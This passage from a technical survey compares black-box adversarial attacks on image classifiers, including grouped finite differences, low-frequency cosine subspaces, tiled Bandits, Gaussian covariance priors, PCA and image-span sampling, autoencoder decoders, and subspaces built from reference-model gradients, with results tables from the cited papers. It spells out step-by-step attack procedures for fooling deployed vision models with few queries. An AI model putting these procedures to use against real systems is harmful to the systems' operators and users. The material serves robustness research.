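The simplest way to reduce the number of directions is to perturb several coordinates together. Bhagoji and colleagues divide the coordinates at random into groups of k. For a group S, let v be the vector with a 1 for each coordinate in S and zeros elsewhere. Every coordinate in the group then receives the same estimate, the group's average slope:

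ĝⱼ = [L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v)] / 2hk, for every j in S

Each group takes two queries, so a gradient takes 2⌈m/k⌉. The text of the paper gives half that number, but its results count both queries. They compare groups of eight with full finite differences in untargeted attacks under an L∞ limit:

| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, single coordinates | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
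| One step, groups of 8 | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Many steps, single coordinates | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
| Many steps, groups of 8 | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |

With many steps, grouping saves seven eighths of the queries and costs almost nothing in success. But this isn't evidence that random groups span a good subspace. Suppose the slopes have mean zero and equal variance, and let r be the average correlation between two slopes in the same group. The squared sum of a group's slopes has k terms from the slopes themselves and k(k − 1) cross terms, each smaller by the factor r. It follows that

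ρ² = [1 + (k − 1)·r] / k

With m/k groups, the saving over the full space, ρ²·m/n, is 1 + (k − 1)·r. Two random coordinates are usually far apart, so r is close to zero and the saving is close to 1. Groups of eight then give a cosine of √(1/8), about 0.35, the same as an equal number of random directions. Grouping still works here because signed steps can work with a poor estimate and the attack draws new groups for each gradient, so later steps can pick up what earlier ones missed. Bhagoji and colleagues found that groups beat SPSA, a full-space method, at about the same number of queries (99.0% against 88.0% on CIFAR-10), but they also found SPSA much more sensitive to its step sizes, which may account for the gap.

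According to the formula, putting neighbouring pixels in the same group works better. Ilyas and colleagues divide the image into square tiles and give all pixels in a tile the same value, separately for each colour channel. For 6×6-pixel tiles, k = 36, and an average correlation of only 0.1 would make each query worth 4.5 full-space queries, with ρ at about 0.35. In larger tiles, more pixels share each query, but they are further apart, so r falls and lowers the ceiling on the cosine.

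To check whether real gradients have this structure, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each entry in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images with the average over its tile. This averaging projects a gradient onto the tile subspace, so the cosine between the averaged and original gradients equals the captured share. The cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

### Smooth patterns

Tiles have sharp edges, but nothing makes the gradient change abruptly at a tile's border. QEBA-S, a version of QEBA, avoids these edges by using bilinear upsampling. The attacker draws random numbers on a coarse grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, filling in the pixels between grid points by linear interpolation in both directions. With a reduction factor of 4, a 224×224 image needs a 56×56 grid for each of three colour channels, which gives the 9,408 dimensions of the worked example. The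 patterns for neighbouring grid points overlap, so they are not orthogonal. Strictly, the theorem applies only after the attacker replaces them with an orthonormal basis of the same subspace.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses, provides an orthonormal basis directly. For a channel of N×N pixels, the basis pattern with frequencies j₁ and j₂ has at pixel (i₁, i₂) a value proportional to

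cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/N] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/N]

where all four indices run from 0 to N − 1. If both frequencies are zero, the pattern is constant. As they increase, it alternates between light and dark more and more rapidly. For a row of two pixels, the transform gives precisely the vectors u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 from the background section, and keeping only u₁ is low-frequency sampling in its smallest form.

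Sampling takes three steps:

1. The attacker draws random coefficients for the lowest N/f frequencies in each direction, where f is the reduction factor.
2. All other coefficients are zero.
3. The inverse transform turns the coefficients into a pattern of pixels, without changing the vector's length.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, introduced this construction to black-box attacks. They reasoned that JPEG can discard high frequencies because low frequencies hold most of what defines an image's content, so a network trained to recognise that content probably responds mainly to low frequencies too. They first tested this by adding random noise of equal length from different subspaces to 1,000 ImageNet images. The noise fooled a ResNet-50 least often when it came from the full space and most often with f = 8, which leaves one sixty-fourth of the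 dimensions.

A subspace may be easy to search and still lack a good solution. To test for this, Guo and colleagues ran the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distortion, inside low-frequency subspaces of different sizes:

| Space searched | Dimensions | Success | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| f = 8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
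| f = 16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| f = 32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

With 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeds on every image, and the L2 norm rises from about 2.0 to 3.2, below the common limit of 5. With 147 dimensions, it fails on almost half the images. The mean distortion in the last row is slightly lower than in the row above, presumably because it excludes the images on which the attack failed.

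In black-box attacks, low-frequency noise reduced the median number of queries for a targeted NES attack on ResNet-50 from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8. Because f was only 2 here, the saving could not have exceeded a factor of four even if the subspace had contained the whole gradient. The median for an untargeted Boundary Attack fell from 4,020 to 1,128, a factor of 3.6, with success defined as an L2 distance below 12.3. Part of this saving came from another change in the low-frequency version, in which Guo and colleagues also fixed the size of the noise steps and so cut the queries per round from two to one. Dividing out that factor leaves a saving of about 1.8, the same as for NES.

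The best frequency range also differed between images, so their Boundary Attack starts several runs with values of f from 4 to 32 and repeatedly stops the less successful half until one remains. Finding the best size can take queries, even though the basis itself needs no data.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) suggests that restricting the search to low frequencies helps because of the frequencies chosen, not because the search is smaller. The paper compared equal numbers of low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, and the low ones always gave the highest success rate. Smoothing filters and coarse grids performed similarly to the low frequencies. The experiments did not measure queries, since the attacks were either white-box or used perturbations computed on other models.

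The construction has hardly changed since. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack that can also push the true label out of the model's top few predictions, samples from the same 9,408 cosine patterns that QEBA used with f = 4. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) still attributes QEBA's improvement over HopSkipJump to local similarity and the low-frequency subspace.

### Carrying the last gradient forward

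Neighbouring pixels give an attacker some advance knowledge of the gradient, and so does the previous step of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. Their attack, Bandits, uses this similarity by keeping the last gradient estimate. The background section compared a simpler version of Bandits with NES. The name comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the outcome of the option chosen.

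The attacker maintains a vector v, the current guess at the gradient, which starts at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. **Probe.** The attacker draws a random vector u and queries the model at x + h(v + δu) and x + h(v − δu), where h and δ are small constants.
2. **Correct.** The difference between the two losses, divided by hδ, is approximately 2(g·u). The attacker multiplies it by u and a learning rate η and adds the result to v.
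3. **Move.** The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction of v, and the next round starts from the new image with the same v.

The correction has the same form as a term of the NES estimate, so v is a running total of such terms. It combines old query results with new ones, and the old ones stay useful as long as the gradient changes direction slowly. In the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, NES made 100 queries for each L∞ step and 10 for each L2 step, while Bandits made two per round. For L∞ attacks, the second step uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1.

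Tiles fit in easily. The attacker stores one entry of v per tile, draws u in the same small space, and enlarges both to full size before querying or changing the image. The full attack uses tiles of 6×6 pixels. On Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Ilyas and colleagues obtained the following results, with means over successful attacks only:

| Attack | L∞ mean queries | L∞ failures | L2 mean queries | L2 failures |
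|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Carry-over | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Carry-over and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

Adding tiles reduced the L∞ failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6% and the mean number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117. If every failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, carry-over alone lowers the L∞ mean by 23% and tiles lower it by a further 44%. Under the L2 limit, the reductions are about 8% and 36%. The tiles, which need no preparation, therefore contributed more than the carry-over.

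Tiling counts as data-free sampling here, because the attacker doesn't need any images to use it. Ilyas and colleagues, however, call the tiles a "data-dependent" prior, because the similarity of neighbouring pixels is a property of the data.

They then attacked two other networks without adjusting any settings. Under the L∞ limit, Bandits with tiles again failed less often than NES, at 3.4% against 10.4% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG-16, and it used about half the queries. In the L2 attack on VGG-16, however, it failed more often than NES, at 17.2% against 11.6%, which is an exception to their statement that it consistently outperforms NES. This may be because the settings were tuned for another network, or because the tiles captured the gradient poorly.

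Do cosine patterns work better than tiles in the same attack? Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, tried both, with an L2 limit of 5 and at most 2,000 queries. The success rates were:

| Carry-over attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| Tiles | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Low-frequency cosines | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |

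Cosines did slightly better than tiles on every network, but the gain from replacing the full space with either subspace was far larger. The exact shape of the patterns seems to matter much less than their coarseness. The cosine basis also had fewer dimensions, 1,500 to 4,000 against 7,500 for the tiles. Li, Ji and colleagues chose its size separately for each network, using 100 validation images. Too few dimensions lowered the success rate, and too many slowed the search. An attacker who cannot experiment on a similar network would have to guess the size, but a moderately wrong guess need not ruin the attack. On ResNet-50, the success rate stayed near or above 80% for all sizes from 500 to 3,000.

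### A preference instead of a cut-off

An attacker using a subspace samples the directions inside it and ignores the rest. Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, instead assign directions degrees of plausibility. They treat the gradient as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which specifies how strongly any two entries of the gradient tend to vary together. They found substantial correlation between nearby pixels in the gradients of 100 MNIST images and 50 ImageNet images.

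Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixels whose gradient entries have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, and that the attacker has measured only the first entry, which is 4. Least squares sets the unmeasured entry to zero and returns (4, 0). The covariance model sets it to its most plausible value, 0.6 × 4, and returns (4, 2.4). If the true gradient is (4, 3), the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient rises from 0.80 to 0.99. If it is (4, −3), the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.38. The model therefore makes the estimate worse when the target doesn't follow the assumed correlation, but further measurements can still correct the second entry, whereas no number of queries could do so in a hard subspace containing only u₁.

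For the general case, put the probes into the rows of a matrix X and the measured changes in the loss into a vector y. With Λ = Σ⁻¹ and measurement noise of variance σ², the estimate is

ĝ = (Λ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ Xᵀy/σ²

If Λ is the identity matrix and the noise is negligible, this formula gives the minimum-norm least-squares solution from the previous section. That solution is optimal for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient, and the new formula differs only in the attacker's assumptions about the gradient.

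A full covariance matrix for a 224×224 colour image would have 150,528 rows and columns. Sahu and colleagues make it manageable by assuming that the relation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. Λ then needs only three or four numbers, such as one for each pixel with itself, one for adjacent pixels and one for adjacent colour channels. Multiplying by Λ is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform reduces to a separate multiplication for each frequency. Low-frequency waves have the highest expected variance, so the attack uses them as its probes. This justifies the choice of low frequencies by the correlation between neighbouring pixels, whereas Guo and colleagues had justified it by analogy with image compression.

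The attack estimates the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single signed step. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, Sahu and colleagues report these success rates, with the mean queries of successful attacks in brackets:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5% (453) | 55.7% (464) | 45.0% (448) |
| NES with Fourier directions | 84.4% (395) | 70.5% (406) | 53.6% (418) |
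| Bandits with tiles | 85.8% (141) | 77.5% (190) | 68.4% (204) |
| Covariance model | 95.2% (57) | 92.0% (84) | 75.0% (170) |

The attack in the second row differs from NES only in its directions, so the directions account for its gain of 9 to 15 percentage points. The covariance model adds more, but an attack that estimates no gradient succeeded more often than any of these on all three networks.

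On MNIST, the single step overtook the white-box fast gradient sign method after about 75 queries, even though that method uses the true gradient. Sahu and colleagues credit the structure that the model takes from other images. Another likely reason is that the fairly long probes measure how the loss changes over a distance, while the true gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. Either way, the cosine with the local gradient does not fully determine how well an attack works.

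The method still needs a little data. To fit the parameters for an ImageNet classifier, the attacker needs 10 additional images and 10 queries to the target for each image. Sahu and colleagues count these queries in their comparison, which adds an average of 0.2 queries per attack.

### What if the gradient is not smooth?

Every subspace built from neighbouring pixels or low frequencies assumes that the inputs have a spatial order and that the target's gradient follows it. The columns in a table of bank-account features have an arbitrary order, so cosine patterns over them would amount to a random subspace, which neither helps nor hurts at first but later limits how much of the gradient the attack can recover. A classifier that relies mainly on fine texture would be worse for the attacker, because a smooth subspace could then hold less than its proportional share of the gradient. Guo and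 colleagues expected similar methods to work on speech and time series, which have an order in time, but they tested only images.

Even in ordinary images, fixed blocks can cut across the structure that makes them useful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, call this problem gain cancellation. When a block contains slopes of opposite signs, their effects offset each other and the attacker learns little from the query. The paper's attack adapts to each image. It applies the cosine transform to small blocks of the clean image, uses the frequency statistics to draw a first perturbation, and then changes the signs of whole coherent regions of that perturbation. Drawing the first perturbation takes no queries, and the attacker needs neither auxiliary images nor a reference model.

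Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that this starting point has a higher expected cosine with the gradient's signs than a random one. They report that the attack also works on artificially corrupted photographs and on biomedical images, where an assumption drawn from clean everyday photographs might have failed. This partly answers the objection, but biomedical images still have neighbouring pixels that belong to the same tissue, so the result provides little evidence about inputs without spatial order.

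An attacker with score feedback can test the smoothness assumption. The average squared slope along random unit directions is ‖g‖²/m in the full space and ρ²‖g‖²/n in the subspace. Their ratio, ρ²·m/n, is also the factor by which the subspace multiplies the value of each query. The test needs few queries because it measures only how steep the loss is, not which way it slopes. With 50 directions from each space, or 200 queries in total, the attacker can measure the ratio to within about 30%. That is enough to distinguish a fourfold reduction in queries from none, and to return to the full space if the subspace is a poor match.

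If the correlation between two gradient entries depends only on their relative position, the Fourier waves are already the principal components of the gradients, apart from effects at the image's edges. PCA on any number of gradients would then give no better basis, and it would require extra data and computation. A learned linear subspace can do better only if the gradients also have structure tied to particular places in the image or to the objects that tend to appear there.

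## The case for directions learned from auxiliary images

Smooth patterns and tiles miss much of the structure in photographs. The sky is usually at the top, the subject is usually near the middle, and a bright background tends to brighten all four corners together. An attacker with a set of pictures can use PCA to find such regularities and probe along the directions it finds, without labels or a second classifier. PCA also picks up correlations between coordinates that are not neighbours, so in principle it suits inputs such as a table of bank-account features, where low frequencies have no meaning.

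The case depends on a classifier's loss changing mostly along the directions in which its inputs vary. This is plausible because training on images doesn't teach a network to respond to variation that the images never show. Most of the variation in images also lies in a small number of directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, ran PCA on all of CIFAR-10 and found that 98 of the 3,072 components account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. If gradients followed the same pattern, a few hundred directions would be nearly enough to estimate them.

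### Measuring the slope along principal components

Bhagoji and colleagues offered PCA as a more principled alternative to their random groups of coordinates. The attacker computes the principal components of a set of representative images and keeps the k with the largest variance, u₁ to u_k. The finite differences then run along these components instead of single coordinates, and the estimate is the sum of the k slopes, each multiplied by its component:

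ĝ = Σ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / 2h · uᵢ

On CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues keep 400 components. At two queries per component, estimating a gradient takes 800 queries, 87% fewer than the 6,144 needed to estimate it one coordinate at a time. On MNIST, they keep 100 components, which takes 200 queries instead of 1,568.

Because the attacker measures every direction in the subspace, the estimate is the gradient's projection onto that subspace, apart from small errors due to curvature. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient therefore equals the captured share ρ. A randomly oriented subspace of 400 dimensions would have a ρ of about √(400/3,072), or 0.36, so the principal components are worth computing only if their ρ is higher.

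Bhagoji and colleagues report how often a single signed step succeeds, but not ρ. On MNIST, the success rate falls only from 92.9% to 88.1% when the attacker uses 100 components instead of all 784 coordinates. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 86.0% to 66.9% with 400 components, and doubling the permitted L∞ change raises it to 80.1%. These experiments slightly favour the attacker because, according to the paper's supplement, the components were computed from the images under attack. Someone attacking a single photograph would first have to find other images to compute them from.

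### Replacing only the sampler

On ImageNet, measuring every direction of a useful subspace at every step would take too many queries. The spanning attack of Wang and colleagues instead draws random directions from the subspace, and it fits inside an existing attack:

1. **Collect.** The attacker gathers about 1,000 unlabelled images and treats each as a vector of 150,528 numbers.
2. **Orthonormalise.** The attacker turns the images into an orthonormal basis. The Gram–Schmidt process does this by taking the images in turn, subtracting from each its projection onto the vectors already found, and scaling the remainder to length 1.
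3. **Replace the sampler.** Wherever the original attack draws a random vector with m entries, the attacker draws a random combination of the n basis vectors, scaled by √(m/n) as in the background section.
4. **Attack.** Everything else stays as it was, including the step sizes and the stopping rule.

Two three-pixel images, (2, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 3), illustrate the arithmetic. The first has length 3, so u₁ = (2, 2, 1)/3. The second has a dot product of 3 with u₁, and subtracting 3u₁ from it leaves (1, −2, 2), which also has length 3, so u₂ = (1, −2, 2)/3. If the random weights are 1 and −1, the probe is √(3/2)·(u₁ − u₂). Its length is √3, which is also the length of a three-pixel vector whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attack never probes along (2, −1, −2), because that direction is at right angles to both images.

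With 1,000 images, n is at most 1,000, which is 0.66% of the input dimensions. Apart from the effect of subtracting the mean image, PCA would find the same subspace, but it would also rank the directions. The spanning attack doesn't need a ranking because it uses the whole subspace, and drawing the weights from a normal distribution makes every direction in it equally likely.

The replacement works because adding or rescaling vectors from a subspace never produces a vector outside it. In the random gradient-free method (RGF), the gradient estimate is a weighted sum of the random probes. Each L2 step adds a multiple of that estimate to the perturbation, and enforcing the L2 limit only shortens the perturbation. If every probe lies in the span, the final perturbation does too. The same holds for Boundary Attack, which adds up random steps, and for Sign-OPT, which adjusts its search direction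 by weighted random vectors. Wang and colleagues call any such method a random attack.

The argument does not apply to the signed steps of an L∞ attack, because taking the sign of each entry of a vector in the subspace generally produces a vector outside it. An attacker can still draw the probes from the subspace, but the perturbation will not stay there. Wang and colleagues considered only L2 limits.

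They tested four attacks on three ImageNet networks: two that use score feedback (RGF and SPSA) and two that use decision feedback (Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT). All the attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image and an L2 limit of 12.27. They attacked 1,000 images with the score-based methods and 100 with the decision-based ones. The basis came from another 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives mean queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets:

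| Attack and source of directions | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, full space | 590 (97.1%) | 390 (96.6%) | 528 (98.1%) |
| RGF, span of images | 330 (99.1%) | 261 (97.5%) | 272 (99.5%) |
| SPSA, full space | 585 (97.2%) | 386 (96.8%) | 553 (98.4%) |
| SPSA, span of images | 331 (99.1%) | 263 (97.5%) | 300 (99.7%) |
| Boundary, full space | 4,134 (72%) | 3,467 (81%) | 3,807 (67%) |
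| Boundary, span of images | 3,198 (88%) | 2,973 (94%) | 3,063 (89%) |
| Sign-OPT, full space | 2,392 (97%) | 1,665 (100%) | 2,407 (98%) |
| Sign-OPT, span of images | 1,053 (100%) | 841 (100%) | 1,014 (100%) |

The span lowered the mean number of queries in all twelve comparisons, and the success rate rose in all but one, where it was already 100%. The gain is larger if each failure is counted as 10,000 queries. The means on ResNet-50 then fall from about 860 to 420 for RGF, from 5,780 to 4,010 for Boundary Attack, and from 2,620 to 1,050 for Sign-OPT. Wang and colleagues changed only the source of the directions, so these comparisons are unusually well controlled.

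The median RGF attack on ResNet-50 took 358 queries in the full space and 205 in the span. Both numbers are one more than a multiple of 51, which is consistent with each step using 50 queries along random directions and one at the current image. If so, the median attack took seven steps in the full space and four in the span.

The saving gives an estimate of how much of the gradient the span contains. By the rule from the previous section, a subspace multiplies the value of each query by ρ²·m/n. For RGF on ResNet-50, this factor is about 1.8 and n/m is 0.66%, so ρ² is about 1.2% and ρ is about 0.11. The estimate is rough because success does not depend on the cosine alone, but it suggests that the span saves queries despite missing nearly all of the gradient, because it holds almost twice its proportional share.

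With a small ρ, a successful perturbation inside the span must be larger. If the loss were linear, the shortest one would be 1/ρ times as long as the shortest one overall, or about nine times as long for ρ = 0.11. The L2 limit of 12.27 is large enough to allow this, but it is well over twice the common limit of 5. However, when Wang and colleagues repeated the RGF comparison on ResNet-50 with other limits, the span kept its advantage at all of them.

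The experiments also included an attack that trains its own reference models, here with only 1,000 labelled images. It succeeded on only 58.7% of the images against ResNet-50, with a mean of 641 queries. Its inventors used 75,000 labelled images and designed it for L∞ limits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the attack can perform. It does support the narrower point that a small set of images may be enough to define a subspace but too small to train a classifier.

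### Learning a decoder

A neural network can also learn the search space. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so it needs neither labels nor queries to the target model. The attacker then discards the encoder, searches over codes z, and submits x + D(z), where D is the decoder. The code has 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers for ImageNet, about 1.15% of the dimensions of a 299×299 colour image, and 192 for CIFAR-10.

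The decoder is nonlinear, so its possible outputs form a curved surface instead of a subspace. An autoencoder can therefore represent a range of patterns that no single set of 3,072 basis vectors could produce. Tu and colleagues chose it because successful perturbations often contain a faint trace of the target class's shape, which a network trained to reconstruct images might produce easily.

AutoZOOM also offers a decoder that needs no training, the bilinear enlargement of a small grid that QEBA-S also uses. With either decoder, the attack replaces ZOO's coordinate-by-coordinate estimates with a random direction in the small space:

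ĝ = b · [F(z + βu) − F(z)] / β · u

Here F is the attack's objective as a function of the code, u is a random vector of length 1, β is the size of the probe, and b is a scaling constant. Each step takes two queries, whereas a step of ZOO takes 256. Once the attack has found a misclassified image, it can average several directions per step to reduce the distortion. Tu and colleagues found little benefit from using more than four.

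They compared both decoders in ZOO and in AutoZOOM, using targeted attacks. These are the mean queries until the first success:

| Attack and decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 612 | 624 | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 |

*AutoZOOM* reports at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, but most of this reduction comes from the new gradient estimator. On ImageNet, changing the estimator while keeping the bilinear decoder reduces queries by a factor of 156, and replacing that decoder with the trained autoencoder saves another 5%. The test used only 50 ImageNet images, so the 5% difference could easily be chance. Searching a small space does matter, since the ImageNet attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries without a decoder, but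 the untrained bilinear decoder provides nearly all of that benefit.

The autoencoder helped most on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the mean number of queries from 624 to 259. Even there, its advantage depended on the constant that weighs misclassification against distortion. In the runs shown in the table, its first successful adversarial images were more distorted than the bilinear decoder's, and it needed more queries to bring the distortion below a common threshold (991 against 835). With a constant one tenth as large, it needed far fewer queries than the bilinear decoder (346 against 1,006).

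Tu and colleagues conclude that the gain from the autoencoder is sometimes marginal, even though they invented its learned search space. They recommend the fixed bilinear version for testing a model's robustness because it is easy to set up and needs no training.

Later attacks use more powerful image generators. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) gives the example of AdvFlow, which starts from a pre-trained normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into structured output through invertible steps. AdvFlow then uses NES queries to adjust the flow to the target model.

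### Do classifiers respond to the directions in which images vary?

PCA ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, which need not match how much they affect a classifier's loss. For example, a faint texture may change the label even when a large change in overall brightness does not. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST results give some reason to doubt that the variance retained predicts an attack's success. The 400 components that Bhagoji and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 account for more than 95% of the variance in the images, and the 100 they used on MNIST account for somewhat less. Yet the single-step attack's success rate fell by 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and only 5 on MNIST.

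Work on detecting adversarial images raised this doubt before these attacks existed. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images have abnormally large coefficients on the low-ranked principal components, and used this to build a detector. However, their measure divides each coefficient by its usual size, so even a tiny change looks large along a direction in which images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the pattern on MNIST to a peculiarity of the dataset, whose last 74 components have almost no variation. They also constructed adversarial examples that change only the leading components and escape the detector. Adversarial examples therefore exist inside such a subspace, but this doesn't show that a black-box attacker can find them with few queries.

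More recent work has measured the perturbations directly. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that most of an adversarial perturbation lies outside the components that explain the most variance. The lowest-variance components together contribute 40% to 80% of the perturbation, depending on the model and task, but each contributes very little. The middle components contribute the most per direction. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) likewise found that the decision boundary was closer along components 100 to 1,000 than along the first few. An attacker who keeps only the leading components may therefore omit the most useful ones, and Wang and colleagues got slightly better results after dropping the most prominent directions of their image set.

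There is a theoretical reason to expect some of the gradient to lie outside the span of any images. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose training data lie entirely in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs. The part of the weights perpendicular to the data therefore keeps its random initial value, and the trained network still responds to changes in those directions. They prove that the gradient in these directions is large, and that it is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions. Because this part of the gradient comes from the random initial weights, it cannot be learned from any collection of images. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect, and real images only approximately lie in a subspace, so the theorem does not determine how large this part is in an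 ImageNet classifier. Wang and colleagues had already proved a result more favourable to learning directions from images, which is that the smallest adversarial perturbations for nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines are combinations of training images, but they left the question open for neural networks.

Liu and colleagues raised the objection again in 2026, arguing that earlier work had relied on the low-dimensional structure of images when it should have used that of perturbations. Their attack on an EfficientNet reached a median L2 distortion of 1.40, compared with 16.33 for an attack based on image structure. But the image-based attack separates each picture into a simple background and a sparse foreground and changes only the foreground. PCA and the spanning attack do not work that way, so the gap is not evidence against them.

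The objection limits how much images can help, but they can still be useful, since a span of 1,000 images needs to capture only 0.66% of the gradient's squared length to match random directions from the full image space. Choosing directions by the classifier's sensitivity instead of the images' variation requires gradients, which the attacker has to get from another model.

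## The case for borrowing gradients from other models

Classifiers trained on similar images tend to learn similar features, and an adversarial example computed on one often fools another. An attacker can exploit this without first querying the target, by running a white-box attack on a reference model and sending the result to the target. But if the result fails, this approach gives the attacker no way to correct it. The methods below use the reference gradient as a guess at the target's gradient, which the attacker can check and improve by querying the target.

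A reference model's gradient can save many queries even if it is only weakly aligned with the target's. Let α be the cosine similarity between the two gradients on the same image. An estimate from B random directions has a cosine similarity of √(B/m) with the target's gradient, so the reference gradient is as accurate as an estimate from α²·m random directions. With α = 0.1 on a 224×224 image, that is about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries with paired probes. The attacker can replace these queries with one computation on their own hardware.

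Several reference models are better than one. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) note that the gradients of different models are nearly orthogonal. If k orthogonal gradients each have a cosine of α with the target's gradient, their span captures a share ρ = α√k of it, so nine references with α = 0.1 would give ρ = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Yan, Guo and Zhang projected a target's gradient onto the span of up to nine reference gradients. These spans captured more of the gradient than the same number of random directions did, and attacks confined to them failed less often.

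### Subspaces prepared in advance

QEBA-I, a third version of QEBA, uses reference gradients only to build a subspace before the attack. Li and colleagues computed the gradients of five pretrained ImageNet networks at many images and averaged the five gradients for each image. They then ran PCA on the averages and kept the first 9,408 components. (They report using 280,000 images from part of the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000, so either the number or the source is presumably wrong.) The attack is the same as with smooth patterns, except that the probes are random combinations of these components.

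PCA on gradients ranks directions by how strongly classifiers respond to them, which avoids the main objection to PCA on images. Apart from the effect of subtracting the mean, no other 9,408-dimensional subspace contains more of the reference gradients' total squared length than the one PCA finds. How much of the target's gradient it contains depends on how similar the target is to the reference models. Li and colleagues expected the components to be fairly stable across models, so they did not require the reference models to share the target's training data.

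QEBA-I was tested in targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, with 50 pairs of starting and original images. An attack succeeded if it reached a mean squared error of at most 0.001, equivalent to an L2 distance of about 12.3. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump had succeeded on 16% of the pairs and QEBA-I on 36%. After 10,000, the rates were 50% and 74%. QEBA-I clearly beat HopSkipJump, which samples in the full space, but it did no better than QEBA's two data-free subspaces.

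The low-rank attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 replaces PCA with a neural network and filters the gradients first. It has four steps:

1. **Gradients.** The attacker computes the gradient of a DenseNet-121, the reference model, at each of 9,000 auxiliary images.
2. **Attribution.** An attribution map scores every pixel by how much it contributed to the reference model's decision. Multiplying the gradient by the map, pixel by pixel, gives a masked gradient in which the important regions dominate.
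3. **Compression.** An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild both versions. If g is the gradient, k the masked gradient, and ĝ and k̂ their reconstructions, training minimises ‖g − ĝ‖² + β‖k − k̂‖² on average, where β is a constant.
4. **Decoding.** The attacker draws random codes, and the decoder turns each into a direction. An existing attack then uses these directions in place of its random vectors.

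Liu and colleagues used the mask because gradients are noisy. Networks built from piecewise-linear units can have very different gradients at neighbouring inputs, and they wanted the autoencoder to learn the part of the gradient that other models are likely to share. Masked gradients gave better results than plain gradients alone, and the choice of attribution method made little difference.

The next table gives median L2 distortions for the original attacks and, after the arrow, for their low-rank versions using GradCAM, one of the attribution methods. Two of the targets classify ImageNet photographs, one recognises bird species, and one recognises car models.

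| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 4.14 → 2.78 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 6.50 → 5.84 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 9.14 → 3.64 |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 9.62 → 6.63 |

The distortion fell in every case, by far the most on the bird classifier. HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to fool that classifier on a third of the images within an L2 distance of 2, while the low-rank version needed fewer than 1,000. With score feedback, the same directions reduced the median distortion of Bandits from 11.18 to 2.73 on birds and from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet.

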